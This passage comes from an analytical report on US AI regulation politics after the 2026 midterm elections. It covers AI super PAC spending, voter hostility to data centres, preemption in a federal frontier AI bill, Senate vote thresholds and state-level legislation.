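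Obernolte's stated aim was a uniform set of rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors' summary presented national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. In return, he accepted audits and emergency orders. Trahan's outline keeps those duties but drops most of the uniformity he wanted in exchange, so it is not surprising that he had not signed on. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without him.

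A federal floor could still bring some uniformity if Congress set it high enough, because a state has little reason to write its own audit rule if the federal rule is already as strict as anything its legislators want. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed something close to this at the December panel. But companies would have to trust all 50 legislatures to be satisfied with the federal rule, and a legislature could decide to go further after a new kind of incident.

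Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose a state required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but only if someone was injured, while the federal act allowed 15 days and covered more incidents. A court could compare the whole laws or each provision separately. Until it decided, a company might have to follow the stricter part of each law.

Trahan probably has less reason to compromise than she did in July, when Democrats were in the minority and a bill without Republican support had no prospect of a vote. Sabatier and Weible list a lack of attractive alternatives among the conditions for a settlement, and in January Trahan will have an alternative, a Democratic bill, because her party will control the agenda in both chambers. But that alternative may be less attractive than it looks, because the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and,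 in practice, the president's signature.

### What the campaign money bought

Both coalitions also tried to influence who would cast those votes, mainly through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

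NDTV Profit reported that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided at the time. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower combined total of $79 million for AI super PACs. That figure covers only House and Senate seats, which may explain part of the gap, since Leading the Future also spent on a governor's race in Florida.

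Leading the Future had a much higher win rate than Public First (85% to 59%), but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Suppose a fund backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance. About 42 of the 48 should win even if the fund's money changes no votes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed campaign finance records from shortly before the election and found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

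Spending on safe seats can still be a sensible way to gain influence. A member with a safe seat often serves for decades and may come to chair a committee. A group that mostly wants to block bills needs only a few allies in positions to stop them. Win rates cannot measure this kind of influence, because its effects would be hearings that were never held and clauses that were quietly removed from bills.

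It is also unclear how loyal the politicians backed by Leading the Future will be to its donors. The group spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican who won the governorship but supported state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

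The most expensive contest over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Although Public First spent more, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's spending against Bores may have kept an unusually knowledgeable legislator out of Congress without electing an opponent of regulation.

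Opponents of regulation probably cared as much about deterring other legislators as about defeating Bores. A legislator in another state who saw $8 million spent against the author of an AI law might decide to work on something else. No public record would show how many did. The contest also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million after pressure from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Two authors of state AI bills, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

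Competitive races are a better test of money's influence than safe ones, although there are few of them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, spending $74.7 million on those losing sides. However, more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI money. The table lists the contests in which White reports spending by AI groups.

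| Contest | AI group's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for the Republican | Republican lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: about $1 million for the Republican | Republican lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican | Republican lost |
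| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Republican lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Republican lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for the Republican | Republican lost |
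| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for the Republican | Republican lost |

The Republican lost eight of these nine contests, regardless of which AI group was spending. Public First backed a Republican who lost in Alabama and a Democrat who won in Colorado, and party is the obvious difference between them. The results therefore reflect a bad year for Republicans much more than voters' views on AI policy. They are also only weak evidence that the spending was useless, since a losing candidate might have lost by more without it.

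Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina is the most interesting of these results because the state is heavily Republican. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending there at $4.8 million, a little above White's figure. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Voters may well have been more put off by the AI money than persuaded by it, but nobody has separated that effect from the national swing.

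### Data centres and safety rules

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, which looks like the rise in salience that the attention view requires. But Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the answers as being about data centres specifically. It reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

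These percentages probably overstate how many votes the issue decided, because a voter asked about one issue at a time can call several issues major. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. In a broader analysis, CBS News (2026) attributed the result mainly to the economy and disapproval of President Trump. CBS and NBC have shared an exit poll in past elections, so their agreement may not be independent evidence.

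Even so, AI probably matters more to voters than it did in 2025, when very few people named technology in response to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. The two questions are too different to compare directly, but candidates' behaviour also suggests an increase. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost to a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who called it a pause "in name only", as Nazzaro and Frazin report.

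People who oppose data centres do not necessarily want AI safety rules. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, people explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of responses, harm to the quality of life in 15%, higher utility bills in 10%, and broad distrust of AI or its industry in 13%. A legislator could address most of these complaints with a construction ban or a rule on electricity prices, without requiring developers to test their models.

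The two concerns do overlap. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also oppose a data centre nearby, and in NBC's poll two thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it. Data centres may be the part of the industry that people can see and vote on. Voters approved restrictions on them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But unlike the risks that frontier rules address, the burdens of a data centre fall on identifiable neighbours, who have a strong reason to organise.

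Public hostility to data centres did not stop senators from supporting them, at least when a bill offered something to both parties. On November 20, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up permits for data centres, renewable energy and other projects on federal land. Fourteen Democrats and one independent supported it, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step forward* (2026). The House began debating it on December 1. Members could defend the bill as a way to lower energy and housing costs, and two of the four members who wrote it were Democrats who had long wanted faster approval for clean power.

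### The votes a federal law would need

With their new majorities, Democrats can pass a bill through the House without any Republican votes, but House passage alone doesn't make it federal law. The table is based on every member voting and Democrats staying united.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Further votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
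| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |

Democrats need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and pass a bill the president is willing to sign. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, or a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and more than a sixth of the House's. The president's position therefore matters more than any plausible gain in seats. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with their own votes, but their 56 Senate votes would not be enough to override a veto.

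In terms of veto player theory, the election replaced the Republican leaders of both chambers but left the president and the filibuster in place. House seats beyond the 218 Democrats needed for a majority make almost no difference. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters after the election, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

Four Republican senators could plausibly support some AI regulation. Josh Hawley already supports binding duties on AI companies, and other Republicans have backed rules to protect children. But they might not support a particular bill, and if their four votes decide the outcome, they can demand large concessions. The White House has asked for a single light national standard since March, so the president and some of these senators would probably want broad preemption in return for their agreement, which is the part of the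 July bargain that Trahan's outline removed.

Democrats will have to choose between a bill that satisfies their coalition and one that might become law before a new president takes office in January 2029. A bill with floor preemption, which would leave states the power to go further, could pass the House and give the party a campaign issue. The July text would have a better chance in the Senate but would take that power away. Safety groups have a reason to wait if they expect a friendlier president in 2029, and a reason to compromise if they expect dangerous systems before then.

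Supporters of preemption would have just as much trouble finding the votes. If all 44 Republicans in the next Senate voted to override state laws, they would need 16 Democrats to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. In the House, they would need up to 45 Democrats for a majority, and Democratic leaders would have to allow the vote. The permit bill won 15 votes from outside the Republican party, but preemption is less popular with Democrats than cheap energy is. Even if the same 15 senators joined every Republican, the total would be 59.

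Both sides could attach their proposals to the annual defence bill, which the president cannot easily veto. Lau and colleagues report that in November members of both parties were trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the bill, with support from both parties' House leaders. A Democratic Congress could try the same with incident reporting. But the bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans failed to attach preemption to it in 2025, when they controlled both chambers.

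A majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent, and Democrats have promised many of both. Investigations could uncover incidents that companies have not disclosed, which would help supporters of a reporting law. Democrats still have to agree on who will run the investigations, and delay helps opponents of regulation even if they do nothing to cause it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, has not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader on December 1 over a rival who had supported a joint AI committee.

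### Six states as a test of party control

State legislatures may act sooner than Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took hard-line positions on AI data centres in their campaigns.

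The six new Democratic governments could show whether party control itself affects AI law. If it does, safety bills that stalled in those states in 2025 and 2026 should pass in 2027 and 2028, while similar bills should keep failing in states where control did not change. Fiefia has promised to try again in Utah, which Republicans still control, so his second attempt could serve as one comparison.

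Counting new laws would be a poor test. Brennen's enactment rates are 69% for fully Democratic states and 61% for fully Republican ones. Applied to six states, they predict 4.1 and 3.7 states with a new AI law, a difference too small to detect. Frontier safety laws are rarer. Three of the roughly 16 states that Democrats fully controlled in 2026 had one by the end of that year. If each of the six new states has the same chance of passing one, there is a 29% probability that none does.

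Researchers would get a clearer answer by following the same bills through the change of control, especially if they recorded where each one had stopped before. A bill that died in a Republican committee and then passed a Democratic one would be good evidence that party control mattered. But the voters who replaced legislators in the November wave were also angrier about AI than they had been two years earlier. Separating the effect of party control from that of public anger would require bills that have little to do with data centres, such as those on whistleblower protection at frontier developers. If Congress enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act first, states could no longer impose new audit or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, and researchers would lose the most important bills in the comparison.
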